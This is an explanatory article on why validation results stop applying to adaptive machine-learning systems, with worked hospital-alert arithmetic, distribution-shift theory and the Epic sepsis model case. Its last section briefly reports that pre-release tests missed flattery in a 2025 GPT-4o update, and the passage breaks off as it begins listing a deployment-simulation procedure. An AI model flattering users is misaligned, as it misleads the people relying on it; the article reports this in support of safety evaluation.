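# Validation mismatch, weak robustness and failed explanations in adaptive machine-learning systems

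## Adaptive systems and what it means to validate them

A machine-learning program gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Many such programs stay fixed after release, but in an *adaptive system* the learned component, memory or decision rule keeps changing in response to new data. The setting in which the system works changes too, as hospitals admit different patients and roads carry new kinds of vehicle. These changes make it harder to decide whether the system is safe, because much of the evidence comes from tests of the system and its setting as they were at the time.

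Such a system can fail in at least three ways that are easy to confuse. Its test results may not apply where people use it (validation mismatch). A small or unusual change in its inputs may make it perform badly (weak robustness). The explanations of its outputs may mislead the people who rely on them.

### Learned components and how they change

A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour its makers fitted to data. *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021), a review of the field, uses a standard definition of learning from Tom Mitchell, under which a program learns if its performance at some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with experience. For example, a hospital's computer might raise an alert when a patient on a ward seems likely to become dangerously ill. The experience is the records of past patients, the task is to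 identify patients who need an alert, and the measure is the share of patients the computer gets wrong.

The final draft of *Medical devices* (2026), a guide to the risks of medical machine learning from the International Organization for Standardization, distinguishes the learning *algorithm* from the *model*. The algorithm calculates a set of numbers, called parameters, from data, and the model uses them to make predictions. In ordinary products the algorithm has stopped running by the time of release, but in adaptive products it, or a similar process, keeps running. The *update rule* is the procedure that uses new data or feedback to change the system.

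In a *locked system*, the learned component stays fixed after release until its maker replaces it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gave an early definition in its 2019 discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The paper defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm can give different answers for the same patient record before and after an update. The paper splits adaptation into two stages: learning, in which new cases determine how the algorithm's behaviour should change, and updating, in which the new version goes into service. Any testing of the new version has to happen between these stages, but some designs leave no gap between them.

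How much room there is depends on the kind of adaptation. The maker of the hospital's alert model uses *periodic retraining*. Once a month it collects recent records, refits the model and releases the result. The hospital's system is therefore locked within each month but adaptive over a year, with twelve versions. In *continuous online learning*, as Gheibi and colleagues describe it, data arrive one after another, and the model updates on each item before handling the next.

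Retraining of this sort usually needs *labels*, the correct answers, which here means a record of which patients actually became ill. A system can also adapt to unlabelled inputs during use. For instance, an image model that receives pictures from a new scanner can re-estimate their average brightness and contrast and rescale its internal values to match. This is quick, takes little computation, and can be done on the day the scanner changes, before any labels exist. Without labels, however, the system cannot directly check whether the adjustment made its answers better or worse.

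Agents that change through stored memory are harder to classify. An agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps. Some agents write notes when a task ends and read them when a similar task comes up. The language model's parameters stay fixed, but the same request can lead to different actions on Monday and Friday because the notes have changed. An inspector who looked only at the parameters would miss this and call the agent locked. An FDA glossary describes a locked model as one whose parameters *or configuration* nobody can update, and such an agent doesn't fit that description because its notes are part of its configuration.

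Software engineers also use the term "self-adaptive systems" in a wider sense. Gheibi and colleagues describe a pair of programs in which one monitors the other, analyses its state, plans a change and carries it out. Their example is a cloud service that adds computing capacity as its workload rises. A learned component may help by predicting the workload, but the change can be to an ordinary setting rather than to the learned component.

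In *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, Hatherley and Sparrow (2023) point out that an adaptive system will vary between sites as well as over time if each copy learns from the site where it works. If ten hospitals each let their copy of the alert model retrain monthly on local patients, there will be 120 versions by the end of a year, and two of them may give different results for the same patient. Makers can sometimes prevent this by *federated learning*, in which the sites pool what their copies have learned while the patient data stay at each site. This requires computing equipment and common data formats that some hospitals cannot afford, and it gives up the advantage of fitting each copy to its own patients. When Hatherley and Sparrow wrote, regulators had approved only locked systems for medical use.

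### Verification, validation and operating conditions

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) draws safety engineering's traditional distinction between *verification*, which is checking that a system was built to its specification, and *validation*, which is checking that it is fit for its purpose. A bridge that matches its drawings perfectly but stands in the wrong place would pass verification and fail validation.

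Learned components do not fit this scheme because they have no written specification to check against. Their specification is in effect the set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the assumption of smoothness, which means that an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs. Engineers cannot prove this for large models, so they rely on testing instead, and the quality of the test data matters as much as the quality of the engineering.

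Machine-learning researchers often use "validation" to mean comparing and tuning candidate models before choosing one. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to avoid that usage and to keep the word for objective evidence that a device can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use. A high "validation accuracy" in a research paper may therefore be no evidence of validation in the regulator's sense, because the researchers chose the model for doing well on the same data. Test data must be independent of the data used for training and tuning. The FDA has since made guidance on AI one of its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

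Systems are validated for intended operating conditions. For a medical device, these include the patients, the users, the place of care and the equipment that supplies the inputs. For a vehicle, engineers call these conditions the operational domain, and the National Academies give the example of a driving system meant only for freeways in daylight and good weather. Ideally, such a system detects when it has left its domain and refuses to operate. But the detector may rely on a learned component, for instance to recognise fog, and that component also makes mistakes. Systems can also encounter new things inside their domains, such as new diseases or new vehicles. To estimate how well a system detects these novelties, engineers test it on ones they already know about and assume that future ones will be similar, which they cannot check before release.

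### What one validation result covers

Suppose that the maker of the alert model validated it on a group in which 90% of patients were routine cases and 10% were complex ones, with several illnesses at once. The model was wrong about 2% of the routine patients and 20% of the complex ones. Its overall error rate was

0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.018 + 0.020 = 0.038,

or 3.8%. In a group of 1,000 patients that comes to 18 errors among the 900 routine cases and 20 among the 100 complex ones. More than half of the errors fall on a tenth of the patients. The imbalance is extreme, but the direction is typical: as the National Academies explain, statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases in exchange for doing better on common ones.

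Weyns, Calinescu and colleagues report in *Towards a Research Agenda for Understanding and Managing Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* that researchers have traced the uncertainty in adaptive software to the system itself, its goals, the context in which it runs and the people involved. A validation test holds all of these fixed while it runs.

Validation assumes a fixed version of the model. The 3.8% figure applies to the version the manufacturer tested, and next month's model is a different one. The FDA asks manufacturers to report any difference between the tested and released versions and to assess how it might affect safety. It also wants to be sure that nobody adjusted the model after seeing the test data, because that would make the model look better than it is.

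The measured error rate also depends on the population. With these error rates, the same model would make 2% errors in a hospital that had only routine patients and 20% in one that had only complex patients. The FDA wants results for subgroups as well as the total because good performance in one group can mask bad performance in another. The National Academies describe this problem as frequent for medical imaging systems that are trained on a university hospital's data and then used on military veterans or rural patients. Such a change is called *distribution shift*, which means a change in the frequencies of inputs or outcomes, or in the relation between them. *Validation mismatch* is a broader term for any difference between the test setting and the setting of use that is large enough to matter for performance or safety. A new scanner or staff schedule can also cause it.

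A model's effect also depends on how people respond to it. An alert helps a patient only if a nurse reads it and acts. Hatherley and Sparrow describe *alert fatigue*, in which clinicians respond less and less to a kind of alert they see often, and the opposite problem, *automation bias*, in which they let the machine's cue replace their own checking. Neither problem shows up when a model is tested alone on stored records. For devices that help doctors read medical images, the main evidence therefore usually comes from reader studies, which compare how doctors perform with and without the device.

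Finally, the result depends on how success is measured. An error rate of 3.8% gives a missed emergency the same weight as a false alarm, which doctors would not do. A different measure could reverse the ranking of two versions of the model. ISO advises makers to fix their acceptance criteria at the start of development, because otherwise the test results may influence the choice of criteria.

After a change in any of these, 3.8% is still accurate for the old test, but the new rate is unknown until someone measures it. A system that is updated monthly therefore needs a new measurement every month, or an argument for why one is unnecessary.

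### Robustness, explanation and risk

*Robustness* means keeping acceptable performance under a stated range of disturbances or changed conditions. The FDA glossary lists noisy or missing data, drift in the inputs and deliberate attacks, and gives the example of a tumour classifier trained on standardised images and then used on images with different lighting or resolution. Whether a model counts as robust depends largely on which range is stated. Mathematicians can certify that some small networks resist any change to an image's pixels below a fixed size, but this covers only a narrow class of attacks and does not extend to large networks. The National Academies reported in 2025 that researchers had not got much beyond 70% accuracy on RobustBench, a standard benchmark of resistance to attack. A model can do well on such a benchmark and still fail on complex patients, because they present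 a different kind of disturbance from the attacks it tests.

ISO defines *explainability* as a system's capacity to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. An explanation is meant to answer "why?" without trying to show that the result was the best one. The FDA glossary uses the term for two ideas that are worth separating. An explanation of one output might show a nurse that a fast pulse and low blood pressure triggered a patient's alert. An explanation of the whole model would describe how its score depends on every input for every type of patient, including those for whom it performs badly.

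Hatherley and Sparrow recount a well-known case that shows the difference between explaining one prediction and explaining a whole model. A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia learned to class patients with asthma as low-risk, because of a correlation that was true in the training data but misleading. An accurate explanation of the score for a patient without asthma might not reveal this, and a doctor could read hundreds of such explanations and be reassured. A full account of the model would have to include the rule about asthma, but nobody can yet write a full account of a large neural network.

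Explanations of single outputs can still help with validation. The National Academies mention a system that was meant to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background as evidence for bears. A tool that marks the part of a picture behind each answer can expose such a shortcut if engineers look at enough pictures. A test that swaps the backgrounds can also expose it. Using explanations this way presupposes *explanation fidelity*, which is how closely an explanation matches what determined the output. Fidelity is separate from plausibility, since "fast pulse" sounds right to a doctor whether or not the model used it.

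In medical safety, *risk* is the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO notes that its general AI standards instead define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which suits company planning better than patient care. Under the medical definition, a rare fatal error can be a larger risk than a common, less harmful one. ISO acknowledges that the probability of some machine-learning risks cannot be estimated, and advises judging those risks by severity alone. It also asks manufacturers to account for failures that happen "silently", with no sign to the user. The published specification, ISO (2026), does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI, so it does not cover medical agents built on a large language model.

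### How the three failures connect

Suppose the invented hospital opens a regional unit for complex cases. The mix of patients no longer matches the one in the test, so the figure of 3.8% stops applying. This mismatch does harm because the model is weak on complex patients. If it had been wrong about 2% of both groups, the new mix would not have changed its error rate. The staff might notice the extra errors and report them, but each alert comes with a plausible reason, such as a fast pulse, and there is no explanation when the model fails to raise an alert. These reasons don't show that the patients have changed or that the model handles the new ones badly. Doctors who find the explanations convincing have less reason to ask for a new test. Meanwhile, the maker's next monthly version goes into service with the old figure still attached.

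## How a validation result stops applying

Machine-learning theory has traditionally assumed that the distribution of cases a model meets never changes, and the National Academies point out that the resulting methods break down when it does. Most published scores rest on the same assumption. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) note in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* that evaluating a model by its accuracy on held-out data assumes that the cases in use will follow the distribution of the training data. If the two distributions differ in a known way, simple arithmetic can sometimes adjust the old result for the new setting. That arithmetic is valid only under certain conditions, and most of the failures in this section are violations of one of them.

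### Carrying an error rate over to new patients

Call the distribution of patients in the validation test P and the distribution in use Q. Let h be the model, and let e(x) be the chance that h is wrong about a patient whose record is x. The expected error in the test is the average of e(x) over the patients in P:

err(h, P) = Σ P(x) · e(x)

In use, it is the average over the patients in Q:

err(h, Q) = Σ Q(x) · e(x)

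Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x) changes nothing, so

err(h, Q) = Σ P(x) · [Q(x) / P(x)] · e(x)

The last line is an average over the *test* patients, with each patient weighted by Q(x)/P(x). If a kind of patient is five times as common in use as in the test, each one in the test counts five times. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the same derivation for continuous data. With this weighting, the maker can estimate the error rate in a new hospital without any labels from that hospital, as long as it knows how the mix of patients differs.

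In the invented hospital, complex patients were 10% of the test group and are half of all patients once the regional unit opens. Their weight is 0.50/0.10 = 5, and the weight of routine patients is 0.50/0.90, or about 0.56. The error rate of the unchanged model becomes

0.90 × 0.56 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 5 × 0.20 ≈ 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11,

or 11%, nearly three times the validated figure.

This sum requires separate error rates for the two groups, but the overall rate of 3.8% is enough to set an upper limit. No patient's weight is above 5, so the new error rate cannot be above 5 × 3.8% = 19%. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) derives the general rule that the error is multiplied by at most the largest weight. The new rate would be 19% if the model had made all its test errors on complex patients and 2.1% if it had made them all on routine patients, so the overall rate alone cannot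 narrow the range any further.

Reweighting fails for kinds of patients the test left out. If the test included no children and the hospital starts to admit them, P(x) is zero for a child's record, and calculating the weight means dividing by zero. No reweighting of adults will show how the model performs on children. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual definition of a changed relation between input and outcome also breaks down when the two distributions do not cover the same inputs. It proposes a new definition based on optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

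The method also assumes that e(x) is the same in both settings. For a fixed model, this holds if patients with the same record still have the same chance of each outcome. With only two groups, the assumption is stronger because the new complex patients must also resemble the old ones. A regional unit might well attract the most severe cases, and then both the 20% and the 11% would be out of date.

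Even when both assumptions hold, large weights make the estimate less precise. Suppose the test had 1,000 patients, 100 of them complex. The original 3.8% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. After reweighting, those 100 patients count for half of the result, and the 11% has a standard error of about 2 points. If the maker uses full patient records instead of two groups, it must also estimate the weights, and Kimura and Hino say these estimates are much less accurate when the distributions are far apart. Shrinking the extreme weights, for example by taking their square roots, makes the result more precise but biases it. In the hospital example, taking square roots would give 5.8% instead of 11%.

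### Covariate, label and concept shift

Researchers classify distribution shifts by what stays the same. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change in frequency, but a given input still has the same chance of each outcome. The regional unit is an example if the new patients differ from the old ones only in the proportion who are complex. The reweighting identity handles this kind of shift.

In *label shift*, which Kimura and Hino call target shift, the outcomes change in frequency, but patients with a given outcome look the same as before. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group convened by the British medicines regulator. It gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed how many patients had pneumonia. This is label shift only if the new pneumonia patients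 had records like those of earlier ones, which is doubtful for a new disease. If they did, the maker can reweight by Q(y)/P(y), where y is the outcome.

In *concept shift*, the relation between input and outcome changes. Rotalinti and colleagues mention revised diagnostic thresholds for HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes. If the threshold rises, a patient whose result falls between the old and new thresholds has the same record as before, but the correct label changes from "diabetic" to "not diabetic". Neither kind of reweighting can fix this, because the old labels for such patients are now wrong.

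Real events do not always fit one class. Rotalinti and colleagues use looser definitions, under which target drift is any change in the frequency of outcomes. They count the case of sepsis models that performed poorly in hospitals with a different definition of sepsis as target drift. But if two hospitals give the same patient different labels, the relation between record and label also differs, which is concept shift under the stricter definitions. The classification matters because each class needs a different correction.

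### What unlabelled records can reveal

Hospitals get records immediately and outcomes much later, so it would be useful to work out the new error rate from the records alone. A much cruder alert than the hospital's can serve as an example. It goes off whenever a patient's pulse is above a limit. In its validation test, 50 of 1,000 patients were dangerously ill. The alert went off for 40 of them and for 95 of the other 950. It therefore went off 135 times and was wrong about 105 patients (10 missed and 95 false alarms), an error rate of 10.5%. Some months later it goes off 240 times per 1,000 patients, and nobody yet knows which patients are dangerously ill.

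If this is label shift, the alert still goes off for 80% of ill patients and 10% of the others. The share of ill patients, p, must then satisfy 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.24, which gives p = 20%. Kimura and Hino describe black box shift estimation, which solves the same kind of equation for any number of outcomes. If this is instead covariate shift, patients with a fast pulse still have about a 30% chance of serious illness (40 out of 135), and those with a slower pulse still have about a 1.2% chance (10 out of 865). The same 240 alerts would then imply that about 8% of patients are ill, rather than 20%.

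| Per 1,000 patients | If label shift | If covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 240 | 240 |
| Dangerously ill | 200 | 80 |
| Ill patients missed | 40 | 9 |
| False alarms | 80 | 169 |
| Error rate | 12.0% | 17.8% |

The pulse readings fit both columns equally well. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) constructs a similar example from two overlapping bell curves and proves that the two answers differ for every classifier. A method that is right under one kind of shift is therefore wrong under the other, and the inputs do not show which kind has occurred.

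Concept shift is harder to detect because the inputs need not change. Suppose two hospitals have patient records with exactly the same distribution as in the validation test, but a new guideline has reversed the correct answer for 30% of patients at one of them. A monitoring program that receives only the records gets data from the same distribution at both hospitals. It is therefore equally likely to produce any given estimate at either one, although their true error rates are far apart. Collecting more records does not help, because the hospitals differ only in the correct answers, which the records do not include. Garg and colleagues show more generally that, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy in use can be determined if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave just one possible relation between inputs and outcomes.

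Label-free estimates can still be useful, and Garg and colleagues propose one themselves. Their method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation cases below it equals the model's error rate on those cases. The share of new cases below the same threshold is then the estimate of the new error rate. On a range of image and language benchmarks, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. It works when a shift that makes the model less accurate also makes it less confident. If a revised guideline made the model less accurate, its confidence would not change, because it would receive the same records as before.

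*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces an alarm for models that classify rows of a table. The alarm detects many harmful changes in the inputs without labels, but when the experiment applied concept shifts that cut accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points, detection stayed near its baseline level on nine of ten datasets. The lack of labels also limits systems that give a set of possible answers, with a guarantee that the set will contain the right one at a fixed rate for each outcome. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves an impossibility result for maintaining this guarantee without new labels when inputs and outcomes shift together. A set that lists every possible answer would always meet the guarantee, but it would be no use to a doctor.

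### The Ben-David bound

Reweighting gives an exact answer under strong assumptions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, took the opposite approach and looked for a limit on the new error rate that holds even if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. For a model h from some family of models, such as all networks of a certain design, their bound is

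err(h, Q) ≤ err(h, P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

plus an allowance for sampling error that shrinks as the number of records grows.

The quantity d(P, Q) measures how far apart the two sets of inputs are for this family of models. Any two models in the family disagree on some fraction of patients from P and some fraction of patients from Q. By convention, d is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs of models. Engineers can estimate d from unlabelled records because checking whether two models disagree does not require the right answers. In practice, they train a classifier to tell old records from new ones, and the more accurate it is, the larger their estimate of d.

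The quantity λ is the smallest combined error, on P plus on Q, that any single model in the family can achieve. Call that best model h*. The proof uses it as a stepping stone:

1. On Q, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree.
2. That rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher on Q than on P, by the definition of d.
3. On P, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their errors.

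Adding these up leaves the error of h on P, ½ d, and the two errors of h*, which together are λ.

The bound is very loose for the regional unit. Suppose the family contains two models that disagree about all complex patients and no others. They disagree on 10% of P and 50% of Q, so ½ d is 40 percentage points and the bound is 43.8% plus λ, compared with a true error rate of 11%. The limit of 19% was tighter because it depends on the assumption that the relation between records and outcomes is unchanged, which Ben-David and colleagues do not make.

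The revised guideline shows why λ is needed. The patients have not changed, so d is zero, and the model's error rate under the old guideline is still 3.8%. Nothing the hospital can measure without new labels shows a problem. But no model can match both guidelines for the 30% of patients whose correct answer has flipped, so λ is at least 30 percentage points. The model's true error rate is now between 26% and 34%.

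Calculating λ requires labels from the new setting, because λ includes an error rate on Q. Ben-David and colleagues consider a small λ the most relevant case and give the example of a spam filter, whose users generally agree about what is spam. That assumption is reasonable for spam but would need checking for a hospital with its own coding rules. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) adds that λ is usually intractable to compute for practical families of models, and replaces it with the distance between the old and new labelling rules. This distance is easier to interpret, but it also depends on labels from the new setting. A hospital with enough new labels to estimate λ could use them to measure the model's error directly, so it would not need the bound.

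### Models with equal scores

The same training procedure could have produced a different model with the same validation score but different performance elsewhere. Suppose the maker of the alert had two candidates. The first is wrong for 2% of routine patients and 20% of complex ones, and the second is wrong for 3.8% of each. Both have an error rate of 3.8% in the test, but in the regional unit the first would be wrong for 11% of patients and the second still for 3.8%.

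In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training setting. They identify this as a key reason why models behave unexpectedly badly after release. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices in training such as the starting values of the parameters. They had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with an average of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points.

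The researchers then tested the same 50 networks on pixelated pictures. Average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, over twenty times its earlier value. The lower average reflects a lack of robustness that the whole group shares, while the wider spread indicates underspecification. A network one standard deviation above the average gets 22.1% of pixelated pictures right and a network one standard deviation below gets 17.3%, but their scores on ordinary pictures give almost no basis for choosing between them.

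The group also studied medical models, including ten that analyze photographs of the retina. They tested these ten on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.

Reporting results by subgroup would let the maker of the alert tell the two candidates apart, but this helps only with subgroups that someone has thought of. Ordinary test pictures don't include pixelated ones, and the researchers found the differences by making a new test for pixelated pictures.

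### Mismatches outside the patient mix

A model's inputs can change when the equipment that produces them changes. Rotalinti and colleagues describe an evaluation of a breast-screening system in which a software update to the mammography machine slightly altered the images. The model stayed the same, but the number of women it would have recalled for further tests tripled. They class this as covariate drift. Reweighting old results would be risky, however, because the same shade of grey may now indicate a different kind of tissue. The group recommends resetting the decision threshold for the new software version.

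Staff routines also affect the data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury and found that the models relied partly on when staff had ordered laboratory tests. The time of an order can be informative, since worried doctors order tests at unusual hours. But if a hospital moves its routine blood tests from morning to evening, this signal changes even when patients' kidney function stays the same. The staff who set the schedule have no reason to think they are changing a model's input.

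More things can change in a system built around a language model. The model works from a *prompt*, the written instructions sent with each request, and often calls on *tools*, other programs that look things up or carry out actions. Rewording the prompt changes the input for every patient at once. A smaller change in a tool can also cause trouble. If the laboratory database switches from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, for instance, a blood sugar of 126 arrives as 7. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's strong benchmark score does not establish that the whole system behaves correctly, because information can get lost or altered at every boundary between components. They want engineers to write down what crosses each boundary, including the units and how the system should treat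 unknown values. They write about vehicles and robots, but a system on a hospital ward has the same kind of boundaries.

Finally, the score may not measure the goal well. The alert is meant to find patients who are becoming dangerously ill, but the maker might score it against transfers to intensive care, because these are easy to find in the records. Transfers depend partly on whether a bed is free. When the unit is full, a patient can become critically ill on the ward and be recorded as not having needed an alert. If transfers give the wrong label for about 5% of patients, in either direction, then a measured error rate of 3.8% could mean a true rate anywhere from 1.2% to 8.8%, and a larger test would not narrow this range.

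### When the version in use is not the version tested

All of these mismatches can affect a locked system. An adaptive system has one more, because the model changes too. Let h be the version that the maker tested and h′ the version now in use. The gap between the old result and the present error rate has two parts:

err(h′, Q) − err(h, P) = [err(h, Q) − err(h, P)] + [err(h′, Q) − err(h, Q)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new setting on the old model, and reweighting can sometimes estimate it. The second bracket is the effect of the update, and old test results for h provide no direct evidence about it.

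Suppose that by June the monthly retraining has produced a version that is wrong about 1.6% of routine patients and 23.6% of complex ones. On the original mix, its error rate is 0.90 × 0.016 + 0.10 × 0.236 = 3.8%, the same as before. If the maker reruns the original test and looks only at the total, the update will seem to have changed nothing. In the regional unit, though, the error rate is now 12.6%, which is 8.8 points above the validated figure. The new mix of patients accounts for 7.2 of those points and the update for 1.6. Such drift is plausible because changing only the random seed in the underspecification experiment produced networks with matching scores and different weaknesses, and monthly retraining also changes the data.

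The maker also cannot assume that an update meant to cope with change will do so. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of their table-reading model that its designers had trained on artificial data that drifted over time. Across 14 datasets, this version did not close the performance gap between familiar and shifted data, and on three of them it made results measurably worse.

Testing each version may take longer than the update schedule allows. To measure an error rate near 3.8% with a standard error of one percentage point, the maker needs about 370 labelled patients. A hospital that admits 1,000 patients a month takes 11 days to see that many, and then has to wait for their outcomes. By then the next version may be nearly due. Under continuous online learning, no version lasts long enough to be tested this way, because the version that assessed one patient no longer exists when the next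 arrives.

The alternative is to validate the update rule by using it to produce many versions and measuring how much they vary. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 are a simple example. The spread of their stress-test results gives some idea of what another run of the same procedure would produce, which a test of one copy can't show. But those runs all used the same pictures. Next month's alert model will learn from patients who have not yet arrived, so the maker has to guess what data the update rule will receive, and the evidence is reliable only to the extent that the guess is accurate.

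If an agent's notes change after every task, a later inspector may not be able to tell which version passed a test. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping numbered versions of the written specifications for each boundary and revising them along with the model. An agent's notes would also need numbered versions, with a copy saved for each test.

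## Measured gaps between validation and use

Researchers have measured the gap between performance in validation and in use for a few well-known systems, and it is often large. Its cause is harder to establish because a real setting usually differs from the test in several ways at once, and researchers can isolate the effect of one difference only by holding the others constant.

### The Epic sepsis model

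Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a model that predicts patients' risk of sepsis. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

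In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, whose records Epic had not used in development. The AUROC was 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but it caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, or 67%. Staff would have had to assess about eight patients for each case they found. Of the 843 patients, 660 received antibiotics in time. An alert might have helped the other 183, or about one patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

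Epic disputed the comparison. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company's reply that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and had left out the tuning that a hospital needs to do first. Epic added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. But the threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and raising it would have reduced false alarms but increased missed cases further. The AUROC depends on how the model ranks patients, not on the threshold, so the choice of 6 cannot explain the drop to 0.63.

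In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases from hospital bills and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one the US government uses to judge hospitals. Because both the hospital and the definition of sepsis differed, it is impossible to tell from the two figures alone how much each contributed to the gap.

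In a later study at the Michigan hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) calculated the model's results three times for 77,582 stays, changing only which of its scores counted, based on their timing.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
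| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model, the hospital and the definition of sepsis are the same in every row, but the AUROC falls by 0.40. That is two to three times the gap between Epic and Michigan. The AUROC probably falls because the model uses antibiotics as an input, so the score rises once doctors suspect sepsis and start to treat it. In 85% of the sepsis cases, some sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. A high score at that point mostly reflects what the doctors already think. Thinner records may also explain part of the fall, since a patient whom nobody yet suspects of having sepsis has had fewer tests. Either way, an overall AUROC is poor evidence of early warning. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) argues that performance before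 doctors recognise the illness needs its own test, for each model and each time window.

The patients can also change while the model stays the same. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* mentions distribution shift as a possible cause, but also notes that even accurate alerts become disruptive when hospitals are short-staffed and many patients are critically ill. The study counted alerts, which is not enough to separate these explanations.

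Where a model is used also matters. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran the original model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, using one definition of sepsis throughout. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 between sites, a spread about as wide as the disputed gap. Either a different hospital or a different definition would have a large enough effect to explain the 2021 result on its own.

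The same study tested the version Epic released in 2022, which combines many small decision trees. Each site had adjusted this version to its own past records, and it did better than the original at all of them.

| New version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
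| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

A threshold copied from another hospital could perform badly. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer. The researchers suggest that the model is better at finding infections acquired outside the hospital, which would explain why it did best where more cases began in the emergency department. But the sites also differed in how complex their patients were and how quickly they ran blood tests. The new version gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Four sites are too few to separate these causes.

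The comparison between versions is cleaner because both scored the same patients. But the new version triggered the live alerts while the old one ran silently. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study counted patients as having sepsis only if they had both, so the new version's alerts may have caused some of its correct predictions. The share of patients with sepsis stayed at its historical level after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The new version introduced the redesign and the local adjustment together, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

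The new version depends much less on the doctors' own actions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before any sign that a clinician had recognised sepsis, the new version's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that develops in the next 12 hours. By August 2025, 95 health organisations were using the new version, and more than 100 were still using the original.

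### Simulating a deployment before release

The makers of language models have a similar problem. They often test a new model on prompts that someone wrote or selected to provoke bad behaviour. Such prompts can show that a failure is possible, but they give little idea of how common it will be, and they may miss failures that nobody thought to look for, as OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in a 2025 update to GPT-4o that it soon withdrew. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe an alternative that OpenAI has tried on its GPT-5 series. It draws the test inputs from actual use, so that the reweighting identity needs no weights. The procedure has five steps:

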